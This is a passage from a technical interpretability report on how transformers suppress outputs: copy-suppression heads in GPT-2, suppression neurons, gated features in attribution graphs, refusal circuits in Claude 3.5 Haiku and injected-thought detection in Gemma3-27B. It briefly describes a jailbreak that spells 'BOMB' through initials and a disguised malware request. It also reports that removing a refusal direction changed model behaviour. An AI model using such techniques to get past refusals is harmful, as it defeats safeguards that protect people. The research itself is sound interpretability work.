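With both restrictions, the score was 76.9%. Restricting what the head writes lowers the score more than restricting where it attends: the first alone gives 81.1%, and the second alone gives 95.2%. Part of the loss probably comes from related words, because the ablation discards any part of a write that doesn't align with the source token. In 42% of the pairs examined, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not at the top. In 90% of those cases, the top token was closely related to the source, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons".

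The 76.9% figure depends on the metric. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss but only 45% of the absolute change in loss, which counts helpful and harmful changes alike. The same restrictions on writes and attention also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so 10.7's score, though the highest, is less distinctive than it looks. The claim that this head mainly suppresses copies rests on the weights and the sampled text as much as on the ablation.

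Copy suppression describes what the head does, and hedging may explain why, so the two ideas are compatible. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. However, the head can suppress only tokens it finds in the context, while a pure hedge would lower any overconfident prediction. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether such heads form to reduce overconfidence, to undo naive copying, or to stop the model from repeating the current token, which it tends to do when embedding and unembedding share a matrix. The last reason can't be the only one, since they also found negative heads in models with separate matrices.

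*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports a case that counts against error correction as a general explanation. In small transformers trained to sort lists, a copy-suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot read a mistaken copy and correct it. It seems to make small adjustments to the dominant head's output instead.

The work on ordinary text also shows that a negative sign is not evidence of harm. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 look like defects on the name task, but 10.7 improves the model's predictions on ordinary text on average. It still harms almost as many predictions as it helps, as do most heads in the last three layers, whose direct effects are harmful on more than a quarter of predictions. To find out whether a suppressor harms a model, one has to measure the loss over a broad sample of text.

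### Suppression neurons

MLP neurons also make direct negative writes. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such neurons from the weights alone. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding to get the distribution of its effects on the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary. If a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, its distribution has high kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its extremes. It is a suppression neuron if those extremes are also mostly negative. One in GPT-2 medium lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

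In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about the middle of the network. At the very end, suppression neurons abruptly became the more common type. Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it examined. It suggests that these neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, rule out invalid tokens or adjust confidence.

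Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is most active just before a year, probably because it fires when a year is plausible but uncertain. Someone who compared its activations with the text would conclude that it promotes years. Head 10.7 behaves similarly, attending most to the tokens that the model is already predicting. A suppressor's activity can therefore correlate with the score it lowers, so identifying its effect requires checking the sign of its write or intervening on it.

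Direct logit attribution will miss one kind of neuron that lowers confidence. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has unusually large weights but almost no effect on any particular logit. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation divided the residual stream by a larger number, which moved all the logits closer together and made the predictions less certain. Attribution that holds this divisor fixed gives the neuron a share near zero. The neuron is closer to a general hedge than 10.7 is, because it doesn't write against any particular token.

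### Forbidden answers in Llama-2

Copy suppression in GPT-2 small involves a few heads with a clear common function. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a less tidy form of suppression in a larger model, Llama-2-7b-chat, when it followed an explicit instruction. The instruction was to complete a factual sentence truthfully with one word, without using a certain forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word was either "California", the right answer, or an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

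They divided the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. To rank them, they started from the run that forbade an irrelevant word and replaced one component's output with its output from the run that forbade the right answer. All other components stayed fixed, so this measured only the component's direct effect. Replacing the top 35 components together suppressed the answer as strongly as the instruction forbidding it did. The 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34 components, even though they have more in total.

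This ranking has the same weakness as path patching. A component scores highly if it writes against "California" when the word is forbidden, but also if it only stops writing in favour of it. Of the 35 components, 28 are heads, and for the most important ones the weights and attention patterns support a direct negative write. The top ten heads put 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the others. *Forbidden Facts* also computes a suppression score from each head's OV circuit. The score is the amount the head adds to the logit of the token it reads, minus the amount it adds to the logits of other tokens. The top ten average −1.22, and the rest average 0.12. The remaining seven components are MLPs, which the study did not analyse internally. The instruction may be gating some of them.

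Individual heads differ widely from these averages. The most important head, 18.9, puts 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word and has a suppression score of −2.5. Head 31.27 is also among the top components, but it puts only 0.04% of its attention on the word and scores −0.4. Head 19.13 attends to the forbidden word more than 31.27 does and has a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it isn't one of the 35. A researcher who relied on attention and weights alone would have wrongly picked 19.13 over 31.27.

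Some of the heads also suppress words that are mentioned in the prompt but not forbidden. When the irrelevant word "floor" was forbidden, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant at the start of the prompt lowered this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring only the top suppressor head's output from before this change made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%. This is good causal evidence that the head suppresses "California", even though the word was not forbidden.

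### Newer and larger models

Copy suppression exists beyond GPT-2, though it seems weaker and more spread out. McDougall and colleagues found heads that do it in Llama-2 7B and 13B, but each wrote less strongly against the copied token than head 10.7 does. These models' heads did not divide clearly into positive and negative ones on the name task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the strongest suppressor of the repeated name in fully trained Pythia models, where such heads develop later than copying does. It chose one head per model by mean ablation before examining what the head wrote. In the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the chosen heads' writes projected onto the repeated name's logit with values of −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27. These heads help with the task because the repeated name is the wrong answer. The sign of a head's effect on a logit difference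 depends on which of the two names it suppresses.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examines how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct avoid repeating a city when they list three cities in a country. The evidence favours direct writing over gating. The models seem to promote every city and then subtract the ones already named, rather than turn later heads away from those cities. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28, attention wrote negative logits for the earlier answers, and these writes came from attending to the answers themselves.

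Yan and Jia also conclude that late MLPs amplify the suppression. Blocking attention to an earlier answer made the MLPs give that answer a higher logit. This shows that the MLPs respond to the signal from attention, but they could be writing against the answer or just promoting it less, and the second would be gating. The mechanism may therefore contain both forms of suppression. The study relies mainly on the logit lens and covers only lists that the models got right, which were less than 15% of the total for songs and films.

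*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), whose models include Llama-3.1-8B, concludes that subtraction plays a part in negation, but a smaller one than constructing a representation of the negated concept. With subtraction, a model would represent "not Europe" by suppressing everything related to Europe. In a little over 30% of examples, the tokens that mid-layer attention pushed down most included some related to the negated word, such as "Europeans". The same layers more often promoted a representation of the negated concept.

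Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a weaker case for suppression in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than chance, although a linear classifier could read the right count from the residual stream at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers conclude that components in the last layers suppress the right answer. Their main evidence is that, under the logit lens, the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the correct one grows in those layers.

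This gap can widen without anything acting against the correct count. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the word. A final layer that promotes "1" on every prompt would lower the probability of "2" through the softmax, even if it left the logit of "2" unchanged. The averages also cover only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the output. A classifier can read the count from the residual stream, but that doesn't show that any component writes it towards the logits, and without such a write there is nothing to suppress. Datta and colleagues do have some causal evidence. They patched one late head in Qwen2.5-3B with its activation from a prompt where the answer in question was the correct count, and the logit difference moved 10–15% in the wrong direction. But the logit difference compares the correct count with the other candidates, so the change could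 come from a push towards those. Measuring how the final layers contribute to the logit of the correct count alone would show whether they subtract from it.

### Labels for negative heads

Researchers have given head 10.7 two labels that its behaviour doesn't support. The first describes it as supporting facts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer over the false one more than any other heads did. The paper itself observed that they did this by attending to the false word and lowering its logit.

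*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the heads target falsehoods or copies of any kind. Strengthening the heads' attention raised the share of true answers when the prompt contained a falsehood, but the same heads suppressed the true answer when the prompt contained the true statement. They suppress repetition, so they support the facts only when the repeated word is false. In Pythia-6.9B, the larger of the two models tested, the corresponding heads were more specialised by subject, so a description of a head based on one set of questions may not hold for another.

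The second label confuses negative heads with backup heads, which copy the right name to the output only when the usual name movers are missing. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched GPT-2 small's heads on the name task and calls 10.7 "the backup head" because patching it moved the logit difference strongly in the wrong direction. That result is the mark of a negative head. The confusion is understandable, since ablating the name movers makes both kinds of head shift the logit difference towards the right name, and copy suppression is one source of self-repair. But negative heads do it by subtracting less, and backup heads by adding more. McDougall and colleagues separate them by how they respond when the name movers predict a name, and Wang and colleagues' definition of a backup head adds the contrast in the normal run:

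| | Negative head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the right name in the normal run | Large and negative | Little or none |
| Attention to a name when name movers predict it | More | Less |
| Effect of attending to a name | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |

The normal run and the OV circuit are therefore enough to tell the two apart, without ablating anything.

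## Why a gated feature looks absent, and how to find it

Working backwards from the output finds a direct suppressor, but it can miss both the suppressor and its target under gating, because neither has to contribute directly to the logit. Most of the evidence on such cases concerns learned features rather than heads or neurons, so the evidence depends on how researchers obtain those features and connect them.

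### Features and attribution graphs

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them hard to label. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer with far more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features, and people label them by looking at the text on which they fire. A feature has an encoder vector e, which reads the stream x, and a decoder vector d, which it writes:

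feature output = a d, where a = e·x if e·x is above a threshold θ, and a = 0 otherwise

This is the neuron formula again, with a sharper cut-off. The pre-activation, e·x, has a value whether or not the feature fires.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such networks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to the outputs of later MLP layers. The largest had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

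An attribution graph shows how the features produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = a_s × w_st

where w_st adds up the linear routes by which the source's write reaches the target's encoder. The routes are linear because the method holds the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their actual values, so a suppressor that works by redirecting attention leaves no edge. Under this restriction, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. The researcher then prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

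### How the target and its suppressor both disappear

In the toy gate, the trigger adds 4 to the target's pre-activation and the suppressor subtracts 6, leaving it at −2. The target is therefore inactive, and each of its outgoing edges is 0 × w = 0. Ablating the target has no effect because its activation is already 0. Multiplying the activation by some factor, as Ameisen and colleagues do in most of their interventions, has no effect for the same reason.

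The incoming edges, +4 and −6, are real, but the graph leaves them out because it includes only active features as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method, noting that a feature's inactivity may be the key to a response and that, by default, the graph cannot explain that inactivity. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that takes images as well as text, also includes only active features.

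The suppressor is active, so it starts with a node. But pruning ranks nodes by their paths to the logits, and if the suppressor's only path runs through the silent target, its influence is zero and pruning removes it. Adding the target by hand doesn't help, because the target has no influence on the logits either. The researcher has to trace backwards from the target, as if it were the output. A partly closed gate stays in the graph, but one version of the influence calculation counts every negative edge as zero and would still underestimate the suppressor's influence.

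### Known entities and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The main example in Ameisen and colleagues' account of this limitation is a circuit that controls whether Claude 3.5 Haiku attempts an answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. These features receive input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default.

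When a user asks the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". An ordinary graph of this answer contains features for Jordan and for basketball, which explain why the model prefers basketball to other sports but not why it answers at all. To explain that, the researchers traced back from the "can't answer" features, which were silent or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. They found negative edges into these features from features that represent known entities and questions with known answers.

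Interventions supported this account. Switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and switching on the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

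The same features help explain a mistake that the researchers had not induced. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused. The model therefore gave the false answer partly because a "can't answer" feature did not fire.

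Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found directions in Gemma models that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers had learned the directions from the base model, the version before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

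### Comparing matched prompts

Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and nearly all of them are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by pairing prompts about known entities with prompts about unknown ones and keeping every feature active on at least one prompt in a pair. A feature active only on the Batkin prompt may be suppressed on the Jordan prompt.

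Computing the graphs takes little time, because each pair needs only two. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that one graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, counting only the 7,500 most influential features. Reading the graphs takes much longer, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

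The method returns many features that nothing has suppressed. For example, the basketball features are active for Jordan and silent for Batkin because nothing in the Batkin prompt activates them. The incoming edges distinguish these features from gated ones, since a gated feature still receives the positive input that would otherwise make it fire.

A feature may also be inactive because a near-duplicate is active in its place. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A researcher should therefore compare groups of similar features instead of individual ones.

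The method misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts. If the chat format suppresses a feature, comparing two chat prompts will not reveal it, however different their questions are. The researcher has to guess in advance which change to the prompt would activate the feature.

Another experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how hard it can be to tell suppression from missing input. The prompt gave a phrase whose initials spell "BOMB" and asked the model to combine them and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply before it refused. The attribution graph could not show why it had not refused sooner. Two features that might have triggered refusal were active on "BOMB", but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest level on a direct request. When the researchers switched on a feature for making a bomb at that token, features for harmful requests became active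 and the model could refuse at once.

This suggests that the refusal features were inactive because the model had not yet connected the word with the request. It doesn't rule out suppression, because a large enough positive input can also overcome a suppressor, and the researchers had raised the feature to ten times the level it later reached naturally.

### Ablating features and watching for new activity

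A researcher without a contrast in mind can ablate active features one at a time and see which inactive ones start to fire. Ameisen and colleagues propose this as a possible way to find features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 runs.

A pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, so subtracting one edge estimates what the pre-activation would be without that source. In the toy, this gives −2 − (−6) = 4, which is above the threshold, so the target would fire. This takes less compute because it needs one backward pass per target instead of one run per suppressor. However, the researcher has to choose the targets first, and the estimate assumes that attention would not change.

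*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports an ablation search on networks trained on gene activity in single cells. In the main experiment, the researchers ablated 120 features, 30 in each of four layers, and recorded the changes in later layers. They found 52,116 effects large and consistent enough to count. In about 80% of these, the later feature became less active, as expected if it depended on the ablated one. In the other 20%, roughly 10,400 cases, it became more active, which the researchers interpret as release from suppression. Across all the models and datasets they tested, the share of increases ranged from about 11% to 35%.

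The study calls the 80% "inhibitory" because it names an effect by what the ablation does to the target. In this report's usage, the suppressors are the features behind the other 20%. A reader who took the label at face value would wrongly conclude that these networks consist mostly of suppression.

The search covered fewer than 1% of the features in the four layers and still returned thousands of candidates. Many may not be gates, because an increase can also come from later components that compensate for the loss or from a change in the normalisation divisor, and a feature that was already active can become more active. To look for silenced features, the researcher would keep only those that go from zero to active and then test whether their new activity changes the output.

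Ablating one feature at a time also misses redundant gates and suppression shared by many weak features. Transcoders with a top-k activation function create false positives as well, because they keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. A feature in such a transcoder can become inactive because others have grown, and active again when one of them drops out of the top k, even if its own pre-activation has not changed. Comparing pre-activations avoids mistaking this competition for gating.

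### Weights between features

A third way to find candidates requires no particular prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed that one feature's influence on another splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. For the direct route through the residual stream, the input-independent part is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, called the virtual weight. A large negative virtual weight means the source lowers the target's pre-activation whenever it writes to the position the target reads from.

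For one known target, a researcher needs one dot product per earlier feature, which takes little compute, but checking all pairs among 30 million features would take hundreds of trillions of dot products. The virtual weight also leaves out every route through an attention head.

Most large virtual weights have no function. A model stores many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap, and two that never occur in the same text can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They found that many of the largest weights into a feature that promotes the names of games came from features with no clear connection to games.

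Their remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together:

score = V × mean(a_s a_t) / mean(a_t)

where V is the virtual weight and the means run over a large sample of text. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also removes working gates. If the source always silences the target, a_s and a_t are never above zero together, so their product is always zero, and so is the score.

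To see how the score changes with the strength of the gate in the toy example, suppose the target's trigger always supplies +4 and the suppressor's activation is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

| Virtual weight | Target's activation with the suppressor on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −0.43 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.67 |
| −3 | 1 | −0.60 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 0 | 0 |

The score grows at first, then shrinks as the gate becomes more effective. At −4 the gate closes completely, and the pair gets the same score as two features with no connection. A simpler version, which averages the source's activation over the inputs where the target is active, fails in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such filters will miss cases where one feature consistently prevents another from firing.

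A filter can reduce interference without requiring the two features to fire together. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. A gate and its target can both pass this filter because they can be active on different problems. The same approach would suit the refusal circuit if the set included questions about both known and unknown people. However, the researcher must choose a narrow domain in which both features appear.

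### Excitation and inhibition in vision models

Research on image classifiers offers a way to tell a silenced feature from one that has no reason to fire. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask how a network stops a banana detector from responding to a duck's bill. Researchers usually study a unit through the images that activate it most. Hamblin and colleagues argue that the images that give it the most negative pre-activation are misleading, because pushing a ReLU unit far below its threshold doesn't benefit the network. In their experiment, people could learn to predict a unit's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones for units in the first layer, but not in later layers.

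They look instead for images that excite and inhibit the unit at the same time. They multiply the activation of each unit in an earlier layer by the gradient of the target's pre-activation with respect to that activation. The positive products sum to E⁺, and the absolute values of the negative products sum to E⁻. The pre-activation is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. They take the gradient before the ReLU because the ReLU's own gradient is zero for negative inputs, which would hide the inhibition.

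One example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves of a certain orientation. On patches of uniform colour, the unit's total excitation and total inhibition are both close to zero. On an image that contains the preferred curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, both are large. The unit may be inactive in both cases, but inhibition is responsible only in the second.

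The same totals distinguish the toy cases. For the single gate, E⁺ is 4 and E⁻ is 6. With two redundant gates, E⁺ is still 4 and E⁻ is 12, so the totals reveal the suppression even though removing either gate alone has no effect. For a feature that lacks its trigger, E⁺ is 0.

But large values of both totals don't prove that there is a functional gate. When features overlap, positive input from an unrelated source can leak into a target, and the network may use negative weights to cancel it. Hamblin and colleagues show that this cancellation produces the same pattern as real inhibition. A researcher still has to remove the negative inputs and check that the target becomes active again and changes the output in a way that fits its label.

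*DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for diffusion models, which generate images, and finds features that suppress a competing concept through negative edges. Replacing one concept with another in the image required changing both the features that were present and those that suppressed the alternative.

### Confirming a gate in Gemma3-27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests gating in detail by studying how Gemma3-27B, an open large language model from Google, detects that someone has altered its internal state. The researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream at layer 37 and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model says it does a little under 40% of the time when a vector has been added, and never when none has.

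To find what produces the "No", the researchers computed direct logit attribution for the transcoder features and selected the 200 that most favoured "No" over "Yes", which they call gate features. Many are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. The top-ranked one, feature 9959 in layer 45, fires on ordinary text just before an emphatic "no".

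They then searched earlier layers for features that could be suppressing the gates, which they call evidence carriers. A carrier had to become more active with a stronger injection and correlate with both the detection and the identification of the concept. It also had to satisfy

d_carrier · e_gate < 0

so that its write points against the encoder of a top-ranked gate. This is the virtual weight again, used only for its sign. The carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and the gates lie in layers 45 to 61, so the order allows gating.

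When the researchers ablated all the carriers for feature 9959, a gate, its activation rose from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Ablating features with only weak connections to the gate left its activation close to the original level. Two other gates gave similar results. The increase was expected because the selection rule picks features that push the gate down, but the experiment also shows that the push is large and that the layers in between do not undo it. The gate was still well above zero before the ablation, so this is partial gating, and a graph of active features could include the gate.

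The paper's use of "suppressors" can also be confusing, because it refers to features whose ablation lowers the gate's activation, which means they normally raise it. In the sense used here, the suppressors are the evidence carriers.

The behavioural test is more independent of the selection rule. Ablating the gates in runs with an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Read quickly, this seems to show that the gates help the model detect injections. But "ablating" a feature in this study means restoring the value it has without an injection. If F is the feature's current activation and T is its activation in the uninjected run, the researchers add

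(T − F) d

to the output of the MLP layer. For a gate that the injection has turned down, T is larger than F, so this "ablation" switches the gate back on and restores the "No". Setting the gates to zero would have tested the opposite change.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, and the model then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of cases. Turning the gates down is therefore enough to produce some detection reports, though it doesn't reproduce the full effect.

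The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect in either experiment. A researcher who looked only for active features that promote the answer would have chosen these and missed the mechanism.

The carriers would also have been hard to find by ablating features one at a time. Restoring small groups of them to their uninjected values changed little, but restoring 441,000 of them, about 7% of transcoder features in the layers after the injection, reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. The researchers found them because they had already identified a gate and could check which features pointed against it.

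These results show separately that carriers lower the gates and that lower gates allow detection. A stricter test of the whole chain would restore the carriers while holding the gates at their values from the injected run. If detection stayed near 39%, the carriers would be acting through the gates. They probably act through other routes as well. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with "yes" and name the concept, restoring the carriers reduced its accuracy from 57.7% to 38.3%, while restoring the gates reduced it only to 46.2%. The carriers therefore hold information about the concept that other parts of the model use.

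The study also ranked features by a form of integrated gradients over the injection strength, and feature 9959 again stood out. This method takes about four forward passes per step, however many features there are, but it requires a quantity the researcher can vary smoothly, such as injection strength.

### When the transcoder differs from the model

All of these searches examine the transcoder, which may not compute its outputs the way the model does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list by different steps. Similarly, the toy's direct output, 4 − 4s, and its gated output, ReLU(4 − 6s), agree at s = 0 and s = 1. If the training text contains only those two values, a transcoder can match the model perfectly with either mechanism. Intervening to set s to 0.5 distinguishes them, because the direct output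 is then 2 and the gated output is 1.

Cross-layer transcoders may be especially likely to make this error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a small network with known wiring that computes a Boolean function in two steps. The transcoder produced the right outputs, but its features skipped the intermediate step. If a transcoder skipped a gate in the same way, the graph would contain a known-entity feature that writes directly against refusal, although in the model that feature works by silencing another feature.

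The opposite error is to mistake a direct negative write for a gated or missing feature. Suppose one neuron in an MLP layer writes +4 and another in the same layer writes −4. The layer's total output is zero, so a transcoder trained to reproduce that total has nothing to write and may leave the corresponding feature inactive.

The best protection is to run interventions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for pairs of features, comparing the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the actual effect of ablating it. Rankings by the two measures had a correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the transcoder version and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over more layers. A claim that one feature gates another in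 the next few layers is therefore safer than a claim about features at opposite ends of the network.

A researcher can sometimes check the neurons directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. For such a feature, the researcher can measure the neuron's input and see whether the suspected suppressor pushes it below the neuron's threshold. Other features replace several neurons, as in the paper's example from Gemma 3 4B, on a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red". For these features, the check has to include every neuron involved.

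Error nodes also limit tracing because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so suppression that comes from an error node can't be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

### Showing that a circuit is absent

A failed search is evidence of absence only if the search would have found the circuit had it been there. To test a suspected target, the researcher should remove all of its negative inputs at once on prompts that contain its trigger. If the pre-activation stays below the threshold, the target would be inactive on those prompts even without suppression. The researcher should also check that the same procedure detects a known gate in a comparable model, and that the result holds in the original network as well as in the transcoder.

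Adding the target's decoder vector to the residual stream is also a useful test of the later half of the circuit. If the output doesn't change over a reasonable range of strengths, later layers probably don't use that direction. If it does change, later layers can respond to the feature, but the test doesn't show whether the model ever activates the feature by itself.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that the detection circuit is absent from the base version of Gemma3-27B. In that model, the top-ranked gate responds much less clearly to injection strength. But the researchers measured this with a transcoder trained on the chat version, so the weaker response could partly reflect a poor fit. They got better evidence by swapping the outputs of whole layers between injected and uninjected runs, which requires no transcoder, and found no layer that mattered in the base model.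 However, the base model's rate of reported detections is about 40% with or without an injection, so there was hardly any difference for a swap to remove. The results show that the base model has no working detector, but some of the parts may already exist.

Even in the chat model, a failure to detect an injection doesn't mean the ability is missing. At a lower injection strength, the model detected only 10.8% of injections. Removing a direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

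*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a null result that is harder to interpret. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and looked for features that distinguish confabulation, meaning confident wrong answers, from refusal. Kazei found a clear feature for the opening words of a refusal, but no concentrated feature for confabulation, and interprets this to mean that confabulation is the model's usual attempt to answer when the fact is missing. If so, confabulation need not have a dedicated feature.

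The pattern of refusals supports this. The model refused 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Refusal in this model therefore seems to need a trigger, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it is the default and known entities switch it off.

Adding the refusal feature's direction changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening on each of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Later computation can therefore use the feature, but the result would be the same whether the feature had been suppressed or had never received its trigger. Measuring the positive and negative inputs to the refusal feature on the obscure questions would distinguish these cases. A positive input large enough to activate the feature, outweighed by a negative one, would point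 to gating. Without such a positive input, the model would have had no tendency to refuse those questions.

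## Finding what turns an attention head away

Attribution graphs leave out suppressors that redirect a head's attention by changing its query or keys, so finding them takes other methods. The usual tests give slightly different results here than for a gated neuron or feature, because a softmax has no sharp threshold.

### A softmax with two tokens

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, the first token of the text and a name. The first token has a score of 0, and the head writes nothing when it attends there. The name has a score of 2, and attending to it fully would add 4 to its logit. The attention on the name is

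e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88

so the head writes 0.88 × 4 = 3.52. Now let a suppressor change the query in a way that subtracts 5 from the name's score. The score drops to −3, the attention to 0.05 and the write to 0.19.

Removing the suppressor and letting the head recompute its attention pattern restores 3.33 of its write. If the researcher freezes the pattern first, removing the suppressor restores 0, because the suppressor affected only the pattern. The slope of the write with respect to the score is 4 × 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.18, so for a change of 5 the gradient predicts 0.90, about a quarter of the true effect. A softmax is never completely flat, so the gradient estimate is too small but not zero. It gets closer to zero as the suppression gets stronger.

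*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an attention weight a becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/a). Here that is about 3, and raising the score by 3 does bring the attention to one half. This matters when several heads lower the same score. If five suppressors each subtract 1, removing one restores only 0.29, and the five separate effects add up to less than half of the 3.33 restored by removing all five together.

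Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among queries and keys. To avoid them, they recompute the softmax exactly after changing a query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example this gives 3.33, because the write is linear in the attention weight. For a whole model, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

Gradients can also be small because two tokens carry the same content. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to an attention score nearly vanishes when the tokens that share the attention have similar values, because attention lost by one goes to the other. If the example has a second copy of the name, also with a score of 2, the unsuppressed head writes 3.75. Subtracting 5 from one copy's score lowers this only to 3.53, while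 subtracting 5 from both lowers it to 0.36. A researcher who tests the keys one at a time could therefore miss the effect, but a suppressor that changes the query can lower both scores at once.

### Tracing the S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are the standard example of a gate on attention. In the name task, they turn the name movers away from "John", which also sends them towards "Mary". To see why, suppose the toy head can attend to three tokens: the first token, with a score of 0, and "Mary" and "John", with a score of 2 each. The head puts 47% of its attention on each name, so it adds nothing to the logit difference. Subtracting 5 from John's score leaves 88% of the attention on "Mary" and less than 1% on "John", and the head now adds 3.48 to the logit difference. Nearly half of that gain comes from a higher "Mary" logit, although the suppressor changed only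 John's score.

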